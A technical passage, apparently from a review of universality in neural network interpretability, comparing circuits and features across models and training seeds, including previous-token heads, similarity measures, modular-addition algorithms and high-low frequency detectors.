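| Configurational | Its geometry in weight or activation space | The head's weights lie in the same region of weight space as those of similar heads in other models |

Trott regards function as the minimal standard, and probably the only one that two circuits must meet to count as implementing the same function. The other axes describe further ways the circuits can be alike. For example, two heads that perform the same function might form at different times, and a researcher might then be able to trace the delay to a difference between the models. Claims on these axes also make a prediction more precise, and so riskier.

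The configurational axis is the hardest to use, because "the same region of weight space" has no meaning until someone removes the arbitrary orderings and rotations. Induction heads do well on the other four axes, since they occur in models of many sizes, form at similar points in training, sit at similar relative depths, and by definition work with a previous-token head. Trott knew of no study that had tested them on the configurational axis.

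### When previous-token heads form, and where

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on heads that attend to the previous token. The study covered nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M), or 36 networks in all, at 16 checkpoints each. Every network read sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a sentence of n tokens, Trott scored each head h by

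R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j. The score is the average share of attention that goes to the previous token. A head that always looks one token back scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones would score about 0.14 in a sentence of 20 tokens.

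At each checkpoint, Trott took the highest-scoring head in each network. In all four model sizes, the top score began to climb steeply at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 networks accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.95) and put the onset between 512 and 2,000 steps. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for seeds of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger models, the score rose slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

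The R² is impressive but easy to overrate, because most of the variation is between low scores before the onset and high scores after it. Any curve that rises at the right time will fit well. All 36 networks also had the same corpus and number of training steps, so the study can't show whether the onset depends on the tokens processed or on some other part of the shared training setup.

Agreement on position was much weaker. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but little consistency overall. The positional results also changed qualitatively when Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, although the timing results did not.

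Trott measured attention but did not remove any heads, so the study does not establish what the heads contribute to the models' predictions. The comparison was also retrospective, but its results suggest a prediction that can be tested, which is that a tenth seed of Pythia-160M should show the onset between 512 and 2,000 steps. A model trained on a different corpus or with a different batch size would be a harder test.

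### Methods of matching, from rigid to flexible

Trott's score is the most rigid kind of matching method. The researcher applies one fixed test to every head in both models and fits nothing to the data. Their only choice is to pick the highest-scoring head.

A more flexible method is to match each component to its closest counterpart. For a neuron in model A, the researcher records its activations on a set of inputs and finds the neuron in model B whose activations correlate best with them. Studies of "universal" neurons across seeds use this method. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match attention heads in a similar way. They run 100 prompts through two models trained from different seeds, compute the cosine similarity between the heads' attention patterns, and keep each head's best match in the same layer.

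When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer, the scores rose slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates. The scores fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Because attention weights are never negative, the cosine is never negative either, and two heads that both attend mostly to the first token would score highly even if they had nothing else in common. A threshold such as 0.7 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the prompts and the pool of candidates.

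Similarity indices compare whole layers. One of the most widely used is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for this purpose. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers on the same n inputs, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Rotating a layer or multiplying all its activations by a constant makes no difference, but stretching some directions more than others does. That suits a transformer's residual stream, where rotation may be arbitrary. But CKA gives only one number for a whole layer, so it can't show that model B has any particular feature or head.

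Fitted linear maps are more flexible still. Researchers fit a matrix that turns model A's activations into model B's, and count the layers as matching if the result is accurate. They can restrict the matrix to a rotation, called Procrustes alignment, or allow any matrix. They also use such maps to carry probes from one model to another. In a variant called stitching, they connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and check whether the combined network still performs the task.

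A working hybrid does not show that the two halves represented the input in the same way. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites work in which even distant layers of a classifier could be stitched together with high accuracy. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes hybrids that rely on cues neither original network had learned to use.

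The most permissive option is to allow maps of any form. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this option for causal abstraction, in which the researcher takes the part of the activations that supposedly holds one of an algorithm's variables, swaps in its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. They proved that if the map between activations and variables can take any form, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights passed 100% of these tests on sentences of the "John and Mary" kind. Simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, so a researcher could still learn something by limiting the maps' complexity in advance.

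### How flexibility produces false matches

Even the search for a best-correlated neuron can produce convincing matches from nothing. Suppose a neuron in model A is unrelated to every neuron in model B. Over n independent inputs, each correlation will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, so the best match will have a correlation of about

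r_max ≈ √(2 ln N / n)

With 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs, this gives √(18.4/100), or about 0.43. The formula slightly overestimates the true average, which is nearer 0.38, but a researcher who counted 0.35 as a match would still usually find one for every neuron. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) derives the exact limiting distribution.

| Neurons searched | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
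|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Using more inputs helps much more than searching fewer neurons, because the best correlation expected by chance depends on N only through its logarithm. But the inputs have to be independent, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not, so 10,000 tokens from a few documents may be equivalent to only a few hundred independent samples. Reporting only the best pair inflates the correlation further. Among the 100 million pairs between two sets of 10,000 unrelated neurons, the best correlation over 100 inputs would be above 0.5.

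Fitted maps have a similar problem. A linear regression on d unrelated activations and n inputs will account for roughly d/n of the variance by chance, and once d reaches n it can fit the data perfectly. Testing the map on new inputs exposes this overfitting.

CKA has no parameters to fit, but its chance level also depends on width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the score for unrelated layers grows roughly as d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. Two sets of pure noise with 768 dimensions would therefore score about 0.1 on 7,680 inputs, so wider models can look more alike simply because they are wider. Deeper models can also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With M pairs of layers, this can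 raise the chance score by an amount that grows as √(log M).

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that its rows no longer correspond to the other's, recompute the score many times, and compare the real score with the shuffled ones. If the researcher reports the best of many layer pairs, the real score must be compared with the best pair from each shuffle. After this correction, the apparent convergence of larger models largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained. With n inputs, two unrelated layers share only about k/(n − 1) of each input's k nearest neighbours by chance, whatever the layers' width.

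Shuffling can rule out matches due to chance, but not matches due to a trivial shared cause. Two neurons that both respond to the start of a sentence will match better than any shuffled comparison, even if they have nothing else in common. Running the same method on networks with random weights, as Méloux and colleagues did for probes, guards against some of these cases.

### Whether the best fit is the right model

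A map can also predict new data well and still identify the wrong network. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and a data set in which people looked at three pictures and picked the odd one out. They first fitted a linear map for each model to 4.5 million human choices. Then they used one model at a time to generate artificial choices, about as variable as the human ones, and refitted the maps for all 20 models to these choices from scratch. If predictive accuracy identifies the underlying representation, the model that generated the choices should predict new ones best.

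With a few thousand choices, the model that had generated them came first less than 20% of the time. Accuracy rose with more data but stayed below 80% even at 4.2 million choices, compared with 5% for guessing. The errors were systematic, since a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly came first on choices that another model had generated.

Accuracy did not improve when Avitan and Golan gave every model the same 500 dimensions, which suggests that the errors did not arise because some models have more units and therefore larger maps. The errors were linked to how much the fitted map changed a model's pattern of similarities between pictures. More restricted maps made the right model easier to identify but predicted the human choices less well.

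The study compared models with choices, which are far noisier than activations, so the 80% figure doesn't carry over to comparisons between two networks, though the trade-off probably does, at least in part. If a linear map from GPT-2 to an uninspected model predicts its activations well, the researcher should check whether a map from a quite different model would do equally well. If it would, the good fit isn't evidence that the uninspected model shares anything specific to GPT-2.

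### Models that behave alike but differ inside

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared several criteria on the same networks, mainly tiny transformers with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets. McCann set numerical pass marks before the analysis, then compared one seed with four others that shared its input and output weights.

| What McCann compared | Pass mark | Result across four seed pairs |
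|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (average KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical) | Below 0.0001 | Three pairs passed, and the fourth scored 0.00019 |
| Weights, after alignment (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | All failed, at 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effect of removing each of ten components (correlation between predicted and measured) | Above 0.99 | All failed, at 0.52 to 0.69 |

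The component test is close to a cross-model prediction. McCann measured how much each component mattered in the first seed and used those measurements to predict how much it would matter in the others. The same test within the first seed gave a correlation above 0.999, but McCann notes that this was a mathematical identity and not evidence about the mechanism. Only the comparison between seeds could fail, and it failed even though the networks gave almost the same outputs.

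The result depends on pairing the right components. McCann paired them by searching for the reordering and rotation that made the weights most similar. Two of the eight heads had almost no effect when removed but had weights as large as those of useful heads, so they could have misled the search. Correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 might therefore reflect real differences in mechanism, bad pairings, or both.

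McCann also trained an SAE on each network. At the later internal sites, at least 98% of the decoder directions had a counterpart in the other seed with a cosine above 0.5, which is a very good match by the usual measure. Yet when McCann applied one seed's SAE to the other seed's activations, it reconstructed them worse than a constant average would. A single fitted rotation between the two seeds brought the reconstruction score (where 1 is perfect) to within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own network. Across nine seeds of Pythia-70M, scores ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 before rotation and from 0.85 to 0.99 after it.

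McCann concludes that the seeds have the same features in randomly rotated coordinates, but the evidence is stronger for the rotation than for the shared features. In the bracket networks, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the same reconstruction test, so a high score requires little more than matching those two statistics. A stricter test checks whether each feature is active on the same tokens in both seeds. In Pythia-70M, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is still far from a full match.

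The decoder result is also hard to reconcile with a random rotation. By the formula for chance correlations, an unrelated direction in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of about 0.18 with its best match among the roughly 4,000 directions in one of the Pythia SAEs. McCann reports average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93. One possible explanation is that the SAEs started training from the same random directions and many of these barely moved. In that case, the matches would not be evidence about the language models.

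### Which concepts, in which layers

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two independently trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts. For each concept, such as a for loop, one set of prompts used it in its normal role, and a second set put the same keyword where it had no such role, such as in a comment. For each set, Wilam kept the neurons whose activation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value on every prompt. The concept's score was the share of neurons kept for the first set that were not also kept for the second.

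The concepts with the most dedicated neurons were largely the same in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these neurons were in different layers. For both languages, the concept scores peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The sets of active neurons also grew differently from layer to layer. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

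Wilam summarises this as content being universal but its organisation not. On Trott's axes, the models clearly failed to match in position, measured by either layer number or relative depth. The agreement on content is weaker than a functional match, because two models can devote a similar share of neurons to for loops and still use those neurons to compute different things. Some of the agreement may also come from the prompts. Wilam finds that a concept scores higher when its keyword is less ambiguous, and both models would pick up that ambiguity from the programming language. The finding about growth across layers depends on a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it could partly reflect differences in the overall size of the models' activations.

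Wilam tested the neurons' causal effects only for Python in Qwen. For four of the seven concepts reported, removing the concept's dedicated neurons lowered the probability of the right token more in normal prompts than in the misplaced-keyword prompts, and by more than removing random neurons did. Two other concepts had marginal results, and "break" failed.

DeepSeek also shared almost twice as many neurons between equivalent Python and Rust constructs as the other model did. Wilam treats all these differences as signs of two processing styles. If that is right, a third model whose concept scores peak in early layers should also build up active neurons smoothly and share more of them between languages. Any set of differences between only two models will look like two coherent styles, so the third model would be the first real test of the idea.

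## Small networks whose full algorithm has been worked out

Small networks that do arithmetic are easier to compare than code models such as Qwen2.5-Coder, because the task has a known mathematical structure and researchers can run the network on every possible input. Nobody knows the complete algorithm of a code model, so researchers who find similar structure in two of them can't tell how much of the computation they have matched.

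The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 50 + 70 is 7, because 120 − 113 = 7. There are only 113², or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon memorised the pairs it had seen, but took around 10,000 passes through them to get the others right, the kind of delay researchers call grokking.

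### Addition as rotation

The trained network places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores this position as a cosine and a sine. Its attention and feed-forward layers then combine the positions of a and b using two trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

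This gives the position of a + b on the same circle. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the results over all the frequencies it uses. The total is the logit of c, the score from which the network computes the probability of that answer. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

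Adding 50 and 70 at frequency 14 means multiplying each number by 14 and dividing by 113. If full turns are ignored, 50 is 22/113 of the way round the circle and 70 is 76/113. The two angles add up to 98/113 of a turn, which is the position of the correct answer, 7. One circle is not enough because the wrong answer 15 is right next to 7, at 97/113. The network used five frequencies, and numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another.

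| Frequency k | Cosine for c = 7 (correct) | Cosine for c = 15 | Cosine for c = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total, with equal weights | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of these cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. The matrix that turns the neurons' activations into logits lies almost entirely in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. In a random matrix, ten directions would hold about 9% of the variance. The network did worse than guessing when Nanda and colleagues removed those ten directions from the activations, and its loss halved when they kept only those ten.

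### What new seeds had in common

Nanda and colleagues then trained four more networks with the same setup but different random seeds. All four used the same algorithm as the first, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| First network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

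There are 56 different frequencies to choose from, because k and 113 − k give the same waves. Comparing every pair of networks gives three shared frequencies (31, 42 and 52), and we would expect about 2.8 if each network had drawn its frequencies at random. A random guess of five frequencies would have a 1 in 3,819,816 chance of matching the first network's exact set.

Studying the task more closely would not help much in predicting which five frequencies a network will use. If we relabel every number a as 2a modulo 113, addition still works, but every wave has a different frequency. Because 113 is prime, multiplying by a suitable number can turn any frequency into any other. Random starting weights and a random sample of training pairs don't favour one labelling over another, so any set of five frequencies is exactly as likely as 55 others. Without looking at the starting weights or the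 training pairs, a researcher's best guess would be right at most once in 56 tries.

The prediction that a network will use "a sparse set of frequencies" is far easier to satisfy. Nanda and colleagues repeated their analysis on 21 more networks, varying the amount of data, the modulus or the number of layers. All were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and used between two and five frequencies. A prediction of "five or fewer", based only on the first network, would have been right about all of them. It would have failed for five of the six networks trained without weight decay but with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, as these used up to nine frequencies. The count also depends on judgement, because the researchers included any frequency with a "nontrivial" coefficient, so a prediction made in advance would need a numerical threshold.

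Predicting that a network will use five or fewer frequencies is still a fairly strong test. Memorising the sums would give no reason to expect a concentration on a few frequencies, so finding a network that has one is good evidence for the circle algorithm or something close to it. The exact set of frequencies is a bad thing to predict because the algorithm does not imply it, so a wrong guess would not be evidence against the algorithm.

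Sparseness also depends on the architecture. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 23. Each of its 512 hidden neurons learned a single frequency, but together they covered all 11 available frequencies. The network adds with the same kind of waves as the transformer, but a prediction that it would use a sparse set of frequencies would have been wrong.

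### From addition to other groups

Chughtai and colleagues generalised the algorithm from addition to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. For example, the 120 ways of reordering five items form a group called S5, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

The algorithm needs a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements. It has three steps:

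1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, compute the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c.

If c is the right answer, ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)). Each frequency in the earlier algorithm therefore corresponds to one representation.

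S5 has six representations that a network could usefully learn. The simplest, called sign, assigns 1 to a reordering that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is the number of items that stay in place, minus one. For the right answer, all five items stay in place, so the trace is 4. For an answer that is wrong by one swap, three items stay in place, so the trace is 2. Adding the sign widens the gap, because it is 1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one.

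The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied in detail used the sign and standard representations. Its logits had a correlation of 0.509 with the sign traces and 0.767 with the standard traces. The two sets of traces are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations can be added, which shows that the traces together account for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only that part of the logits reduced the loss by 70%.

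The evidence for the multiplication step was less direct. In the neurons that handled the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for 77%. But removing the parts that depended on a or b alone did not change the loss, while removing ρ(ab) made the network useless.

Chughtai and colleagues then tested seven groups with two architectures and four seeds each, and found that all 56 networks used some version of the algorithm. But across 50 seeds of the S5 network, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The most common outcome was two representations, usually sign and standard. The networks generally learned sign first, but the order of the others varied. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

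Some of Chughtai and colleagues' expectations were wrong. They thought S5 networks would not learn representations with matrices larger than 4 × 4, since smaller ones are enough to solve the task, but many networks learned 5 × 5 representations. Overall, they saw compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

The choice was not completely arbitrary, however. No S5 network learned the 6 × 6 representation, and "sign and standard" would have been a reasonable prediction for the next seed. The representations of S5 differ in size and in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, so training can favour some over others. In addition modulo 113, all the frequencies are equivalent, so there is no basis for predicting which ones a network will learn.

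The general account also covers a case that had looked like an exception. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime had found networks that used all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this result came from analyzing the networks with the wrong waves. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With waves defined on the exponents, the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies. This could have been predicted from the representation account, because the nonzero numbers form a group under multiplication and those waves are its representations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features, combined by the same identities,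 in a very different architecture, an image generator that had learned to add.

### The coset dispute

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on reorderings of five and six items. They concluded instead that the network's neurons test whether ab belongs to certain sets of reorderings, called cosets, and that the network never multiplies matrices. For example, all the reorderings that move the first item to the third place form a coset.

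Suppose a neuron tests whether doing b and then a moves the item in place 5 to place 1. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from b, depending on where b moves the item, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from a, depending on which place a moves to place 1. If b moves the item to place 2, it contributes −2, and if a then moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, it contributes 2. The total is zero exactly when b moves the item to the place that a moves to place 1. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and final places, the network can identify every reordering in S5.

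The two accounts predict similar logits. In the simplest case, a network that uses cosets counts the places where ab and c agree, and the trace of the standard representation is that count minus one. The 84.8% figure therefore doesn't help us choose between them. Chughtai and colleagues could also recover the matrices ρ(ab) from the activations after a change of coordinates, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the entries of the standard matrices are a linear function of the 25 yes-or-no facts about which item goes where.

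The accounts make different predictions about individual neurons. If a neuron tests for a coset, the input it receives from a should be the same for all reorderings in that coset. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, and compared each neuron with every subgroup of the group. More than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most of them the variation within cosets was almost zero. Searching through 156 subgroups of S5 could easily produce a match by chance, but not one that close. Apart from the sign, they found no evidence of representation matrices in the embeddings or of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer.

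Stander and colleagues also tested their account with interventions on the S5 networks. Reversing the sign of *a*'s contribution should prevent the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing the signs of both contributions should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the network's ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value should make every test cleaner, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They count the last result against the representation account, which does not predict it.

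That last argument now looks weaker. He and colleagues made the same replacement in their addition network, and accuracy stayed perfect while the loss again fell. Subgroups can't explain the effect there, because 23 is prime and addition modulo 23 therefore has no subgroups of the relevant kind. They explain it by writing ReLU(x) as half of x plus half of |x|, with the x terms canceling across neurons. The evidence about individual neurons is a better reason to prefer the coset account of S5.

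### Clock and pizza

Networks also turned out to differ in the algorithm they use for addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had normal attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight. A network with constant attention can only add the positions of a and b before its feed-forward layer, so it cannot multiply their cosines and sines at that stage.

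Zhong and colleagues concluded that such networks use the midpoint between the two positions. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. They called this the pizza algorithm and the original one the clock. For one frequency, the logits are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

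The extra factor is close to zero when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which puts their midpoint near the centre, where all the slices meet. After the researchers isolated a single circle in one network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula for 75%.

Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the amount of attention and found a clear switch from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher level of attention. This result is useful for prediction because it ties the algorithm to the architecture. But it applied only to networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, which made up 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task. The embeddings of the rest formed lines and more complicated curves. Some of those may still be circles, since plotting waves of different frequencies against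 each other produces similar curves.

### One geometry for both

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that clock and pizza networks are not really different. They build on *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which proposed a single abstract algorithm for addition networks and found that neurons in the first feed-forward layer mostly receive a simple sum of two waves:

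cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If the phases φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), determine the input to all these neurons. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these numbers fill a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. If the phases are unrelated, the calculation needs four numbers, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. This kind of neuron cannot produce the circle that a pure clock would give.

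Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on the clock and pizza networks that the earlier team had published. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the inputs to neurons of one frequency, and the plots showed the disc. This is strong evidence because these same networks had supported the distinction. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with normal attention and those with constant attention again had similar phases. A simpler network that receives a and b side by side, without adding them, formed the torus instead.

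How similar the two kinds of transformer are depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a distance between distributions that is zero if they are identical. When they compared the inputs on which neurons are most active, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.03, against 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the network with the torus. The distance was 0.78 when they compared gradient symmetricity, which Zhong and colleagues had introduced to tell clocks from pizzas and which measures how similarly the logits respond to changes in a and in b. That was the smallest distance between any two of the four architectures in the study, but the others ranged only from 0.97 to 1.35. A few neurons in the networks with normal attention also contained a term for the sum of the two angles, as a clock would.

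The paper showed that "clock" networks contain the disc, which contradicts the claim that attention alone adds the angles. The difference in gradients remains, so calling the networks equivalent means choosing the shape of their activations as the correspondence criterion. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also count the torus as part of the same family, because adding its coordinates in pairs gives the disc. At that level of description, universality looks much stronger than it did when researchers compared lists of frequencies.

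In the dispute over groups, the coset account also redescribes some of the same numbers. But the two sides studied the same kind of network and disagreed about whether it multiplies matrices, which is a question of fact.

### What each account predicts before training

Each account implies something about a network that nobody has trained yet.

| Account | Networks it covers | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
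| Few frequencies | One-layer transformers with weight decay, on addition | The logits are sums of cosines at about five frequencies or fewer |
| Representations | Small networks on any finite group | The logits follow the traces of a few representations, and the hidden neurons multiply matrices |
| Cosets | Networks with one hidden layer, on reorderings | What a neuron receives from one input is constant within each coset of some subgroup |
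| Clock and pizza | Transformers with circular embeddings, on addition | The correct logit depends on a − b with constant attention, but not with normal attention |
| Disc and torus | Networks with one shared embedding, on addition | The first layer forms a disc in transformers and a torus if the network receives a and b side by side |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found evidence against the clock and pizza prediction. They measured how much the correct logit depended on a − b in their own networks, and the results for normal and constant attention overlapped substantially. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict this dependence from the amount of attention.

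None of these accounts predicts which frequencies a network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the starting weights might contain this information, and He and colleagues have since proved that they do in a simplified case. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and each frequency has one phase, φ, in the neuron's input weights and another, ψ, in its output weights. Early in training, each frequency grows independently of the others, at a rate that depends on its current size and on cos(2φ − ψ). A frequency that starts out large, with 2φ close to ψ, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron, so a researcher could calculate before training which frequency will dominate.

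The same work predicts that in a wide network whose neurons cover all frequencies and phases evenly, the logits for x + y should have a main peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 10 + 15 modulo 23, the right answer is 2, and the wrong answers with the highest logits should be 20 and 7. A rival account would be unlikely to predict those two numbers, so this would be a good prediction to test on a new network.

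The proof about starting weights assumes a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs and starts from very small weights. It does not cover transformers, so no one could have used it to predict the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

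## Neurons and learned features across training seeds

Nobody knows the full algorithm of a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, so researchers have to compare such networks part by part. The simplest approach is to train two networks from different seeds and look for neurons that respond to the same inputs.

### Convergent learning

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared neurons across four image classifiers based on AlexNet, which had almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). They recorded every neuron's activations on ImageNet's validation images and correlated them with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network.

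In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations close to 1 and the worst had about 0.3. The later convolutional layers had a similar spread. On average, neurons matched most closely in the first layer and least closely in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also picks up non-linear relationships, left seven of the eight best first-layer pairs unchanged.

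Li and colleagues paired the neurons in two ways. One method gave each neuron its best counterpart, even if several neurons shared it, and the other paired neurons one to one. The methods usually agreed on well-matched neurons, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. One possible reason is that networks use different numbers of neurons to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six neurons and another with five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth neuron with an almost unrelated partner. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces, but not the same individual directions within them. A decade later, researchers proposed a similar explanation for sparse autoencoders.

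### High-low frequency detectors and the mouse brain

Olah's group looked for matches across architectures as well as seeds. The most detailed evidence is in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021), which describes 15 neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to a boundary at a particular angle, with fine texture on one side of its field of view and coarse texture on the other. The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers.

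They also examined the weights behind these detectors in several networks. In each, the detectors combined a group of neurons that responds to high frequencies with a group that responds to low frequencies, placed on opposite sides. *Zoom In* had called for this kind of evidence, since a neuron that merely correlates with a high-low frequency detector could be wired differently. The comparison was retrospective, but it gives a fairly precise prediction that the next convolutional network will have a family of such detectors about 30% of the way through, built from the same two kinds of neurons.

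The biological test that *Zoom In* proposed requires a feature that biologists do not already know about, which rules out curve detectors. Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a similar result in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed mice 5,100 natural images while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but should all excite it strongly. When they showed such images to the mice, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, close to the 85% that the network predicted.

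Many of the neurons had a field of view in two parts. One part responded most strongly to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any patch of a certain texture. In about 77% of neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail than the fixed part.

The researchers noted this resemblance afterwards and were not testing a prediction. Ding and colleagues set out to find which changes in an image the neurons tolerate, and they compare the result with high-low frequency detectors only in their discussion. Nobody had said in advance what share of mouse neurons should behave this way or how to measure it. The two teams were also not entirely separate, since Olah and colleagues had thanked Sophia Sanborn, a co-author of the mouse study, among others in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience.

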